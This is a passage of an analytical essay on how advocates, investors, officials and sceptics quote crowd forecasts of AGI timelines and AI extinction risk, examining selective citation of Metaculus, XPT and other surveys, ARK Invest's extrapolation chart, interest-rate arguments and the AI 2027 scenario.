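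The reader was right about where the explanation belonged. Saying that anyone can join Metaculus takes very few words, and The Decoder did so in a short news report. Yet a later version of *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, with Metaculus figures from July 2025, still has the sentence about experts and still leaves out this explanation. The footnote describes Metaculus only as a platform that combines the predictions of many individuals and has a decent record on AI.

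AISafety.info did act on another complaint. Its article had reported that AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. A reader named Gregor pointed out that this was the survey's date for AI that outperforms people at every task, and that the date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which most of the article's readers won't live to see. AISafety.info replied that the earlier date is probably closer to what "human-level" means if people expect obstacles to automation other than a lack of ability, but wasn't sure that respondents saw it this way. The later version gives both dates, along with a combined median of 2073 for readers who treat them as two wordings of one question. Someone aged 20 in 2025 would be 68 in 2073, so the sentence about "your lifetime" still holds for younger readers.

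The comparison with other forecasts is less favourable. The list included Samotsvety's median of 2041 but not the XPT superforecasters' 2060, which had been public since 2023. But it also included one researcher's median of 2073 and a warning from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that it could take much longer than a decade. The authors cautioned that the choice of surveys and participants was subject to selection bias, and that people who expect AGI soon are probably overrepresented in AI safety.

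They kept quoting Metaculus after its forecast became less favorable to their argument. Between the article's two versions, the median date for general AI moved from 2031 to 2033. They updated the date and deleted their remark that both Metaculus dates had been getting earlier, but they didn't say that one had moved later, and they kept a general statement at the end that forecasts have been shortening. The original forum version, published in 2025, used the June 2024 median of 2031, although a more recent median of April 2030 would have supported the article better. This looks like slow updating rather than a search for the earliest date.

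### Describing more than the forecasters were asked

A 2022 report on climate change and longtermism stated that Metaculus forecasters expected AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. A reader asked how this followed from the Metaculus question's resolution criteria. The author had thought that this was what AGI meant, agreed that the criteria didn't state it, and offered to change the report.

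Neither of the site's AGI questions requires a system to beat people at everything. The author could reply that forecasters answer a question's title and ignore its detailed criteria, so they mean roughly what the report means by "AGI". The reader expected most forecasters to give the criteria considerable weight. The reader added that anyone who thinks the difference between the criteria and the report's definition is small needs to argue for that separately, because the forecast is not evidence for it.

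A survey the same year shows how much the wording could matter. According to AISafety.info, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2059. This is close to the author's description, but the date is 17 years later than the one in the report. Some of the gap surely exists because the forecasters were different people. But a reader who wanted to know when experts expected AI to surpass humans at everything would have learned more from the survey.

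This is a misdescription more than a case of selective citation. The author seems to have quoted the forecast accurately but misunderstood what it was about. The effect on readers is similar, since they come away thinking that forecasters gave an early date for a more powerful system than the one they were asked about.

### The fall from 50 years to five

80,000 Hours opens its review of expert forecasts with a chart of the Metaculus forecast for general AI. According to the caption, the estimate "plummeted from 50 years to five years" in four years. The chart shows years remaining, which fall by one every year even if the predicted date stays the same. The passage of time accounts for about a tenth of the drop, and the rest is because the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier.

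The February 2026 update kept the chart, its caption and a summary line saying that every group had shortened its estimates "in recent years" at the top, and disclosed the later move to 2033 only further down. Each is defensible over five years, but a reader who stopped there wouldn't know that the best-known forecast had recently reversed direction. By early December 2026 the median was only about three years and four months away, so the caption had become too cautious.

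In the chart's caption, 80,000 Hours warns of problems with the definition, and the text covers both those problems and the bias in who forecasts on Metaculus. The organisation concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that the forecasts can neither confirm nor rule out. This conclusion would be just as reasonable without the chart. Judging by the February update, 80,000 Hours passes the test of continuing to quote a source after its forecasts move the other way, although it put the unfavourable news well below the favourable.

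The summary table is less obviously slanted, but it affects the reader more. It lists the date by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving, and it omits the medians. For the XPT superforecasters that date is 2047, although their median was 2060. The column heading is clear, and using the same percentile for every group is fair. Still, a reader who skims the table and mistakes these dates for the groups' expectations will think every group expects AGI years earlier than it does.

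A commenter on the organisation's companion article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, called for less reliance on the heads of AI companies and quoted two much later medians, the researchers' 2116 for automating all jobs and 2081 for AGI from a survey of superforecasters. The review does omit both medians, though it gives the researchers' 20% date for automating all occupations. But the commenter left out the same researchers' median of 2047 for all tasks, and so quoted their survey about as selectively as AISafety.info had, in the opposite direction.

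### PauseAI and the earlier of two questions

The group PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. *Timelines to AGI*, an undated page on its website, gives three forecasts for when AGI or superintelligent AI will arrive: a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027 from Metaculus, a 90% range of 2028 to 2043 from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and 2028 to 2053 from Geoffrey Hinton. The Metaculus date is the earliest of the three, and the page doesn't mention the general AI question.

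At the end of October 2025, that omission made a difference of more than five and a half years. Anthony's question page listed the two medians together, with 17 October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for general AI. PauseAI correctly described its figure as an estimate for "weak AGI", but it didn't explain the four tests, and few people will guess that one of them is a 1984 video game.

The same Metaculus page had a forecast for superintelligence itself. The crowd's median was 32.8 months after weak AGI, with half of the probability between about 9 months and 11 years. Adding the medians gives a rough date of July 2030. That is almost three years before the median date for the first general AI system, so the forecasts can't all be consistent with each other. Still, a campaign group could have quoted the number to alarm people. PauseAI didn't, which makes it less likely that it searched the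 available forecasts for the most frightening ones.

It is hard to judge from an undated page whether PauseAI kept quoting Metaculus as the dates moved. "By 2027" matched the forecast in October 2025, was too early in June 2026, when the weak AGI median on Metaculus had slipped to 2028, and matched again by October 2026. The same would have happened if nobody had edited the page.

PauseAI can fairly reply that its position doesn't depend on the date. On the page, it warns that prediction is difficult and that past experts were too optimistic about AI. It then argues that, with extinction at stake, people should act as if AGI could arrive within months. This is the same argument from stakes as in the 10% post, but without a probability. None of the three forecasts gives a reason to choose months over years, so readers should judge that advice on the stakes and on how soon dangerous systems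 are possible. The "50% by 2027" figure adds urgency to the page, but the argument barely relies on it.

### How common this is

These cases show that some AI risk advocates have quoted early forecasts without later ones, and have described crowds or questions in ways that made the forecasts sound stronger. They can't show how often this happens. Most came to light because a reader complained, and readers have little reason to complain about a forecast quoted with its definition, its date and two competing numbers. Bad citations in speeches or leaflets may also go unnoticed, because the audience doesn't know the questions well enough to object.

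The replies are weak evidence about motive. Readers' challenges led to changes in the 10% post and on AISafety.info, and to an offer to change the climate report. These responses fit carelessness better than deliberate deception. But people who answer critics on a forum are probably more willing than most to correct themselves.

No one seems to have published a count of how often advocates quote the earlier or later of two comparable forecasts. The closest work, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), suggested that people are more likely to publish a prediction of human-level AI if it is early, and that public statements are therefore probably more optimistic than surveys. It also argued that AI experts are a selected group who probably underestimate how long AGI will take. Both claims are about who makes predictions and which predictions become public, so they don't show how campaigners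 use crowd forecasts that are already public.

The median forecast for general AI moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, which would allow a decent test of selective citation. A researcher could collect every mention of the forecast by a fixed list of organisations over those two years and see whether mentions became rarer while the date was moving later. Interest in AI also rises and falls with the news, so the count would need a comparison, such as how often the same organisations quoted forecasts whose dates hadn't moved.

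## How accelerationists, investors and AI companies quote crowd forecasts

An early date for AGI can be a reason to invest in AI or a reason to restrict it. The fullest example of an investor using a crowd forecast this way is a chart in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), the annual research report of an American firm whose funds invest in new technology. AI companies and political accelerationists seem to quote crowd forecasts much less.

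### ARK Invest's chart

ARK's chart "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated" plots how many years Metaculus forecasters expected to wait for general AI, using data up to 3 January 2024. The expected wait averaged 80 years before OpenAI announced GPT-3. It then fell to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8 years during a period when Google demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA 2 and OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4.

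Two lines continue into the future, which ARK labelled "If forecast is well-tuned" and "If forecast error continues". On the simplest reading, the first shows what happens if the crowd is right: the wait shrinks by a year each year, and AGI arrives around the start of 2032. The second shows what happens if the crowd keeps moving its date earlier, as it had since 2020. Anyone who expects those revisions has reason to adopt an earlier date now, so the second line reaches AGI sooner than the forecasters did.

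How much sooner depends on what continues. ARK printed no formula on the chart, and at least three rules would fit the label. The results below use a 50-year wait in August 2020, when Metaculus opened the general AI question, and an 8-year wait in January 2024.

| What continues | Result |
|---|---|
| The wait falls by 12.5 years every year | AGI around August 2024 |
| Each forecast is too long by a factor of 4.4 | AGI around October 2025 |
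| The wait halves every 15 months | Predicted date never earlier than mid-2028 |

The factor of 4.4 comes from treating the January 2024 forecast of eight years as correct. AGI would then have been 11.4 years away in August 2020, when forecasters predicted 50. If the eight-year forecast is too long by the same factor, AGI was 1.8 years away in January 2024.

The halving rule is a straight line on ARK's logarithmic chart, so it never reaches zero. At that rate, a predicted wait of W years shrinks by about 0.55W a year. Once the wait is below 1.8 years, it shrinks by less than one year each year, so the predicted date starts to move later again. Anyone extending the line has to choose how short a wait counts as AGI having arrived.

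The dates from the first two rules have passed, and the general AI question is still open. In early December 2026, the crowd's median date was about three years and four months away. That was between ARK's two labels, since a well-tuned forecast would have implied a wait of about five years and the halving rule about 1.6. But in June 2026 the median was February 2033, about a year later than even the well-tuned forecast implied.

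"Forecast error" is also a misleading name for what ARK extended. Nobody can measure the error in an AGI forecast until AGI arrives, so ARK could only measure revisions, the differences between old forecasts and newer ones. A revision may mean that the old forecast was wrong, that the new one is, or that different people are answering. If a crowd uses its information well, the direction of its last revision shouldn't predict the direction of the next, because its forecast would already include any predictable change. ARK's second line therefore depends on the crowd being slow to learn, and always in the same direction.

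That could be true, since Todd's scoring of recent forecasts found that most groups had underestimated AI progress. But the error would belong to the particular people who made those forecasts, and forecasters differ from one crowd to the next. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts by the group AI Digest. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Fast progress would surprise a crowd like that much less than one that expects to wait 50 years for such machines.

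The 80-year starting point has a separate problem. Metaculus didn't open the general AI question until a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so there were no forecasts on it before then. In a note under the chart, ARK says it derived the green lines, which are its estimates for the stricter kind of AI, from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark". ARK may have derived the 80 years, the most dramatic number on the chart, in the same way.

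ARK named Metaculus, dated the data, summarised the tests (including the model car) and plotted a line for the case in which the forecasters are right, but it left out the wide range around each median. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells funds that should do well if technology advances quickly. Johnson (2024), in *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook*, advised readers to be more sceptical of the report's ideas and noted that ARK's contrarian views had produced some of the decade's poorest-performing funds.

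#### What ARK did when the median moved later

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* (2026) came out in January 2026, when the median forecast for general AI was around 2033. An updated chart would have shown a wait of about seven and a half years, only slightly less than the eight years in January 2024, and would have fit poorly under the old title. The 2026 edition doesn't list Metaculus among its works cited.

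The 2026 edition uses a different chart for AI progress. *AI Productivity* (Downing and Soja, 2026) tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with 80% reliability, using data from the evaluator METR. That length rose from 6 to 31 minutes during 2025. ARK still argued that the consensus was too cautious, and forecast world economic growth of 7.3% in 2030, compared with the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1%.

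ARK stopped quoting Metaculus when the forecast no longer helped its case. This is only weak evidence of selective citation, because measured abilities are better evidence of progress than forecasts, and METR hadn't yet published its measure when ARK drew the 2024 chart. The 2025 edition is a better test of motive because it came out early that year, when the median had moved up to 2030 and would have made the chart look good. If ARK had already dropped the chart by then, the median's later move to 2033 can't have been the reason.

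### David Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He was referring to the prediction that one leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence.

*David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, reproduces the statement. Sacks argued that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics. He said that five large American companies were competing and that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. Models also still needed people to set their goals, prompt them and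 check their output, he added. Cowen agreed. He was pleased with GPT-5 but didn't think it supported the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

The statement contains no crowd forecast. The closest thing to one is a quotation from one entrepreneur, Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of humans and AI.

In July 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2033, about three years later than at the start of the year. Sacks could have cited this as evidence that forecasters themselves had begun to expect AGI later. An opponent could have answered with the weak AGI question, whose median was still 2027 in October.

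Neither date is very relevant to a claim about rapid self-improvement. The Metaculus forecast of the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, with a median of nearly three years, was a better match. Citing it would have given Sacks some support, since the crowd thought a gap of years more likely than one of months. But the crowd also gave roughly a one in four chance that the gap would be less than about nine months, which is hard to reconcile with saying that the narratives "were wrong".

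Sacks's evidence of close competition in August 2025 is a good reason to doubt that a runaway leader had already appeared. It is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do most AI research, because one company could still pull ahead then, even if the lead had kept changing until that point. Sacks partly allowed for this, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". But the rest of his post reads as though the forecast dates had already arrived, when most of the dates that AI risk advocates quoted were still in the future.

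It is hard to find well-documented cases of prominent accelerationists quoting the XPT superforecasters' low estimates of extinction against regulation, even though the estimates seem to suit that argument. One possible reason is that quoting them would mean conceding too much risk. A 0.38% chance of AI killing nearly everyone means an average of about 30 million deaths at today's population, and few people would think that justifies having no rules at all.

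### Market prices as a forecast

Some people who doubt that AI will end in catastrophe cite financial markets instead of crowd forecasts. A share or bond price isn't a crowd forecast in the sense used here, because it isn't an answer to a stated question and never resolves. Deriving a probability of catastrophe from it requires an economic model, and the result depends largely on that model.

In Cowen's version, from Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he argues that people who worry about AI should buy put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set price. They would spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on cheap options that pay only after a very large fall, and keep the rest of their money invested as normal. Few of them do this, and Cowen suggests that deep down they don't think AI will turn out so badly.

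Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. A bet against the market would lose money in the boom, and nobody would be alive to collect on it if AI killed everyone. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would include a period of great alarm when the options could be sold at a profit. He added that if markets are bad at pricing distant risks, as some people say, the options are a better buy.

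So the two men disagree mainly about how likely markets are to crash before a catastrophe, while people can still spend the money. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% over 20 years and thinks half of those cases would begin with a crash. The options would then have about a 0.25% chance of paying out each year, so they would have to return 400 times their price to break even. Cowen's advice makes more sense for someone who also expects smaller AI disasters that humanity would survive, since these would be more likely and the money would be useful afterwards. Someone who believes in a substantial risk of extinction can therefore sensibly decide not to buy the options.

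Even if Cowen is right about what the worriers really believe, that is little evidence about the risk, since many people fail to insure against real dangers.

A more ambitious argument uses interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that rates after inflation would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether it went well or badly. A standard formula shows why:

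r = ρ + θg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates.

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. The rate would be 11% if AI raised growth to 10%, or 8% if growth stayed at 2% but there was a 5% chance of extinction each year. Since actual rates were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. They considered the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that markets price in available information, a reasonable starting assumption.

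A reply on the same forum, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, disputes the inference that low interest rates reflect informed opinion. If a few investors know that a share is too cheap, they can profit by buying it until the price rises. But a bet on higher interest rates ties up their money until they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The sensible response is to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to affect global rates. The reply estimates that tens of millions of people would have to do it.

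This objection seems strong. Long-dated contracts on prediction markets have a similar problem, except that here the winner may never enjoy the payout. If the objection is correct, interest rates are more like a survey of ordinary savers than a forecast by the best-informed investors. They would still be evidence of what most people expect, but only weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

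The interest-rate argument is also a problem for accelerationists, because a low rate is evidence against an AI boom as much as against extinction. Someone who uses it to dismiss the danger while promising explosive growth is citing only half of the result. Cowen avoids this inconsistency because he doubts both extremes.

### AI companies

There is little sign that AI companies rely on crowd forecasts of AGI in their official documents, or that they emphasize prediction-market odds on which of them has the best model. They publish their leaders' own predictions instead. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of powerful capabilities within two or three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

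These forecasts are individual opinions from people with inside knowledge and a lot of money at stake. They aren't crowd forecasts, even when an article lists them beside Metaculus. At the time, the Metaculus median for general AI was about five years away, at the late end of Hassabis's range and well beyond Amodei's. The companies may have chosen not to quote it partly because it would have made Amodei's claim look bold and added little to Hassabis's.

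## How critics and sceptics quote crowd forecasts

Critics can answer an alarming forecast by citing one that gives a later date or a lower risk, or they can argue that no government should act on such numbers. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case for the second argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some critics use both arguments, and they don't always hold the forecasts they like to the same standard as the others.

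### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting AI because of extinction forecasts, though they don't mind people making such forecasts as an academic exercise or for private decisions. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it imposes burdens on them, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would first ask for the evidence.

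A forecaster could offer similar past cases, known as a reference class, as evidence. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

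A forecaster could also use a theory. Nobody has seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of estimates of how much computing power AGI would need, which assume it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the asteroid physics, and the estimates have no bearing on loss of control.

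Estimates that rest on the forecaster's own judgement vary widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it looks like zero on a chart. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these two figures and find a difference of at least a factor of 100. The medians, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, differ by a factor of about eight, which is a bit less than the "order of magnitude or more" that Narayanan and Kapoor mention later.

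### Would anyone notice an exaggerated risk?

People usually trust forecasters because they have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections does not show that someone can predict alien landings, and that even a long record would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. How many events would each have to forecast before F had a 95% chance of having the better average score?

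Call G's minimum ε, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, F's average advantage per event is about

ε²/4 = 0.000025

Luck affects the scores far more than F's advantage does. The standard deviation of a single score is about 0.5, or 20,000 times the advantage. Averaging over N events reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of √N, so the advantage does not match it until N is in the hundreds of millions. Narayanan and Kapoor ignore constant factors and estimate that 1/ε⁴ events are needed, or a hundred million. With the constants included, 95% confidence takes about two billion events. Under the Brier score, their estimate is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from the evidence.

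That conclusion is right about average scores but too strong about the forecasts themselves. Much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events to forecast. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 events are enough. Counting how often the events G puts at 1% happen, instead of comparing scores, takes far fewer. If the true chance of each is one in a million, 300 of them will almost certainly pass with none happening. If the true chance were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

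A few hundred independent questions about unlikely events could expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks a thousandfold, but extinction questions can't provide them. A forecaster could prove reliable on other unlikely events, but Narayanan and Kapoor would object that those events are too unlike extinction. Their argument seems to depend mostly on this objection, which doesn't require the figure of a hundred million.

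Some critics think that scoring pushes estimates up. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of their range. For extinction itself, forecasters have a reason to report low estimates, since nobody would be left to record the score.

High forecasts aren't always exaggerated. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The scoring rule rewards reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the correct figure for calculating expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this feature of the rule in a footnote, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief.

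### Rejecting the numbers and still ranking them

Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who gives any weight to the XPT estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They cite research in which trained forecasters did better than subject experts. But they had just argued that skill at ordinary forecasting is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and Hadshar noted that nobody had evaluated superforecasters on such long-range forecasts. The superforecasters' estimate is the lower of the two, but Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their preference heavily and warn that even this number may be a vast overestimate.

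The essay acknowledges only in a footnote that there may also be reasons why forecasters underestimate the risk. It describes those reasons as less persuasive and outside its scope. People who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates, so they have to defend them.

This is a reasonable rule about who has to argue first, but it can't show whether an estimate is too high. The essay's long section on upward bias covers AI researchers who join the field because they think AI will change the world, and forecasters who overlap with effective altruism. Readers who see that section without its counterpart will naturally conclude that the true risk is lower than the forecasts. A commenter under the essay asked whether uncertainty also means the risk could be higher. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter thought the policies should also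 help if it is high.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because people can know that a measure makes something more likely without knowing how likely it is. But knowing that restrictions raise the risk would require some theory of how AI causes a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a reliable one. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

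Another commenter argued that a low forecast may mean either that AI is safe or that the forecaster expects people to make it safe. The danger from an asteroid is easy to separate from the response to it. But companies try to make AI controllable as part of ordinary product development, so it is hard even to define what the risk would be without any safety work. A government that does nothing because the forecast is 0.38% may therefore be undermining an assumption behind that forecast.

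Narayanan and Kapoor treated a Metaculus forecast more carefully. More than 1,300 forecasters had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor checked the criteria and found that they were based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. Their agreement is consistent with the rest of the essay, in which they accept forecasts of milestones that can be scored later. They said that a 96% chance of real parity would persuade them to treat a safe transition to AGI as a global priority.

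However, they left out the general AI question on the same site, which had a median of 2031 in June 2024. They wrote that forecasters avoid ambiguity by defining AGI through fairly narrow skills such as exams. Two of the general AI question's four tests fit that description, but assembling a model car and fooling hostile judges in a long conversation don't. They would probably have found this definition inadequate too, but they should still have told readers that a stricter question existed and that its median was nine years before 2040.

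Critics who reject probabilities often still need some kind of scale. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan gave a figure of 15% while calling herself an optimist, and say this is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist. Their limit for techno-optimism is therefore about 0.015%, or one twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' median.

In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun calls any estimate of doom a wild guess, then says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, on the other side of the debate, also calls such probabilities wild guesses, and gives 10% to 20%. LeCun commits himself to less by ranking the risks than he would by giving a number, but readers can't tell whether he means 1% or one in a million.

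### The reply from Metaculus

Molly Hickman, a technical product manager at Metaculus who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hickman argued that everybody makes forecasts and that people who avoid numbers make vague ones, and gave the essay's word "negligible" as an example. That was slightly unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor had only said that policies should help even if the risk is negligible. But they also said that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and Hickman reasonably asked by how much.

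Hickman used a hypothetical disagreement to show how comparing changes in people's numerical estimates can reveal who was surprised by an event. A sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and another person puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given the attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The other person, who had given the attack an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

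The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate of one in a million. Hickman calls the change tenfold, but it is thousandfold. A tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent. The error supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

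Hickman's real example is a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, picked this single success, and it concerns geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works.

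Hickman disagrees more seriously with Narayanan and Kapoor about what a record of forecasting AI milestones can show. If AI progress keeps surprising people, Hickman would trust them less when they say that AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such a record as evidence about future milestones, but not about extinction. Hickman's inference is good for claims about the speed of progress but much weaker for claims about danger, since two people could predict every milestone correctly and still disagree about whether a very capable AI would kill anyone.

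### The dates 2081 and 2116

Some sceptics quote 2081 as the superforecasters' date for the arrival of AGI and 2116 as the AI researchers' date. Both are medians from real surveys, but each needs explanation.

The 2116 date is the median forecast for automating every occupation among 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Their median for automating every task was 2047. In the previous year's survey, the median for occupations was 2164, so the date moved 48 years earlier. Anyone quoting such an unstable date ought to say when the researchers gave it.

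The XPT's organisers asked superforecasters for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Their median answers were 1%, 21% and 75%. *Time* magazine later reported 2081 as the year in which a curve fitted to such answers reaches 50%, but no superforecaster gave that year as an answer. A straight line between the last two points would give about 2077, so the choice of curve makes little difference. The choice of question matters more, because the XPT superforecasters' median date for a system that passes four tests was 2060.

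The forecasts also date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025, a sceptic had few newer forecasts from superforecasters to quote, apart from Samotsvety's. A median of 2047 from the superforecasters on the LEAP panel has been available since June 2026. They are a different group using a different definition, but someone who now quotes only 2081 is leaving out the more recent forecast.

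A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025 predicted that there would be no AGI by 2030, partly on the grounds that most experts and superforecasters give dates closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. That was true of the forecasts of 2081 and 2116, which were 56 and 91 years away, but not of the 2047 forecast, which was 22 years away and which the post didn't mention.

A later post on the same forum disclosed much more, including both of the researchers' medians and the dates by which they saw a 10% chance, 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations. The author also cited another superforecaster survey, which gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and warned that both superforecaster surveys came before ChatGPT. The author considered all these numbers guesses, but wanted people who rely on guesses to see the full range, since startlingly early dates are the ones people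 repeat.

The author then put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, while calling this guess as unrigorous as anyone else's. But the XPT superforecasters cited in the post had given a 1% chance by 2030, more than ten times as high for an earlier deadline. Late medians can support the view that AGI is probably decades away, but not near certainty that it won't arrive within seven years, which the early ends of the same forecasts contradict.

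Sceptics also quote a 2025 survey that contains no dates or probabilities. Of the AI researchers who responded, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, thought that "unlikely" could still mean more than a 10% chance, because respondents could have chosen "very unlikely". Another replied that people use these words too differently for anyone to tell, which is the problem Hickman described with verbal forecasts.

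The post cited Metaculus, where the median date for AGI had moved from 2030 to 2033 during the year, and accused people of putting the date off. It calculated in a footnote that at three years per year the median would reach 2057 by 2033, but acknowledged that this reasoning was ridiculous. ARK had seriously extrapolated the crowd's revisions toward earlier dates. The post did not mention that the median had become decades earlier since 2020. By December 2026, the median was back to April 2030.

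### AI 2027 and the dispute over its dates

The post's other example of a slipping forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its dates come from a few authors, so it isn't a crowd forecast. But those authors have published their changes of mind in unusual detail, so we can see who quoted which change.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post that announced it, one of the contributors asked whether the team really expected things to move so fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.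 The contributor suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things moving at least that fast.

In forecasts of when AGI will arrive, the most likely year often comes before the median. Someone might give AGI a 2% chance of arriving in 2025, 9% in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is an 84% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027.

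The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives the median AGI forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

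#### Quoting the later dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, announced the change as breaking news. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, had noticed the change and was angry at having been misled.

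Marcus was right about Kokotajlo, but only narrowly, because a median of 2030 implies slightly less than a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. Marcus also said that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". That term ends in January 2029, and someone with a median of 2030 and wide uncertainty could easily put the chance of AGI by then at one in four. Kokotajlo's revision supported "probably later than 2027", which had already been his own view in April.

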